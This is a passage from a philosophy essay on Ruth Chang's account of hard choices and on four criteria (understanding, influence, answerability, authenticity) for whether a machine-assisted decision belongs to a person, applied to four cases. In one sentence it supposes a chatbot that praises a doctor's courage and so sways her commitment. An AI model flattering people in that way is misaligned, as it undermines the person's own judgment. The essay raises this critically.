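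Chang would say that this program represents incomparability or vagueness rather than parity, and she thinks the difference affects what people may do. If options are incomparable, or if it is vague which is better, nothing about them forbids flipping a coin. In a hard choice, where the options are on a par, she thinks the options themselves never make a coin flip permissible. A person should instead commit to one of them, which creates a new reason to choose it, as committing to a life in music gives someone a new reason to be a musician. Kozlovski compares people who make such choices to authors rather than detectives, and thinks that people who delegated these choices would give up some of their power to shape who they are.

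This makes sense for careers, but it is less clear that coin flips are out of place in other choices. In the experiments on choosing between kidney patients, people offered the option of a coin flip used it in most scenarios. They may have thought the patients' claims were equal, or that a lottery was the fairest way to choose between people whose claims were on a par. Chang could treat fairness as a reason from outside the choice to flip a coin, but for someone waiting for a kidney, fairness seems central to the choice.

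Commitment also works best when people decide about their own lives. Suppose no treatment decision is pending, and the junior doctor finds that telling the patient today and giving her colleague one more day are on a par. She can settle the matter by committing to be a doctor whose patients hear bad news at once. A panel that later judges her can commit the hospital to prompt disclosure in the future, but if she waited, the panel would be unfair to fault her for breaking a commitment that nobody had made when she acted.

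Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person at that point. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports that she wants to change the fundamentals of AI design. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) expresses the hope that machines can be built to respect these features of human values, and says that otherwise people should accept that AI will be of limited use, for tasks such as crunching numbers.

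Either way, someone must decide which choices are hard, and that requires judging values. In the example, a designer who allowed only weights for security between 55% and 60% would have turned a hard choice into an easy one in favour of accounting. A machine can also influence the commitment. If the doctor commits herself to candour after an hour with a chatbot that praised her courage, we would still want to know whether the commitment was hers. And some decisions with a clear answer may still need a person, because the people they affect are entitled to ask someone why. Chang's proposal is a good reason to keep some choices for people, but we still need to say what counts as making a choice oneself.

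### Four criteria and four cases

There are four main criteria for whether a judgment is a person's own: whether she understands the reasons for it, whether she had a real influence on the outcome, whether she can answer for it and whether it fits her values. The table applies them to four cases in which a machine did much of the work.

| Case | Understanding | Influence | Answerability | Authenticity |
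|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user accepts a verdict and can then explain it | Yes | Doubtful, if she would have accepted any verdict | Yes | Unknown |
| An official signs a decision unread | No | No | Owes an answer but has none to give | Possible, by luck |
| A person sends a scripted apology and means it | Yes, if he sees what he did wrong | Yes over whether to apologise, less over the words | Yes | Yes |
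| A committee sees only a machine's summary | Of the summary, not the case | Yes, within what the summary shows | Partly | Only if the missing facts would not have mattered |

A user may understand a machine's verdict well enough to explain it even though the machine determined her conclusion. This happens if she decided to accept the verdict before she read the reasons, and would have learned to explain the opposite verdict just as well. She then contributed only the ability to follow an argument. This may not matter much if she is choosing for herself and can now judge similar cases, but it matters a great deal if she is judging somebody else, because what happens to that person then depends on which verdict the machine produced.

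An official who signs an algorithm's recommendation without reading it neither understands the decision nor influences it. Her signature makes her responsible for a decision she can't explain. Yet the decision may happen to fit her deepest values, so asking only whether it is authentic to her can't show what went wrong.

The apology is harder to classify. Suppose a man missed his sister's operation, and a model writes for him, "I left you alone on the one day you asked me to come." He reads it, realises that this is what he did, and sends it. People have long borrowed words from prayers and greetings cards and been taken to mean them. But in her essay in The Yale Review, Murdoch finds it unclear whether someone who sincerely says "I repent" has thereby repented, even if he goes on to change his life. The decision to apologise is the man's by all four criteria, but his sister may feel that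 part of a good apology is the effort of working out what one did, and she could reasonably say that he didn't notice it himself.

The committee may discuss the summary for two hours, disagree with the machine's recommendation and write excellent reasons. Its discussion would pass every test based only on what happened in the room. The problem shows only when somebody compares the summary with the file. If the line missing from the summary would have changed the members' minds, they misunderstood the case they decided, and they can't answer the daughter when she asks about the remark on the ward.

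A single line could require all four criteria, but many decisions that people make without machines would then fail. A judge may apply a law she thinks unjust, and the ruling is still her own even though it doesn't fit her values. An experienced nurse may recognise cruelty without being able to explain how. Requiring only one criterion would be far too lax, since an official who signs a decision without reading it might meet one by luck. Any other single line would have to rank the criteria, and people can reasonably disagree about the ranking, which makes "assistance" itself rather like a contested value.

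Drawing a separate line for each purpose would avoid that problem. For private advice, the most important things are that the user understands the reasons and that the decision fits her values. An official who decides about other people must have a real influence on the outcome and be able to answer for it, even if she dislikes the rule she applies. A committee also needs access to the original documents. An apology must be sincere and may require some work from the person who sends it.

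Organisations might choose whichever line they can most easily satisfy. A hospital that uses a machine to help rule on complaints could defend an official who never read the file by saying that the decision reflected the hospital's values. It could defend a manager who always follows the machine by saying that she can explain each verdict. To prevent this, the hospital would have to choose the criteria before using the machine, and consult the people it judges as well as its managers. A daughter who had written to complain could then insist that whoever rules on her complaint must have read her letter.
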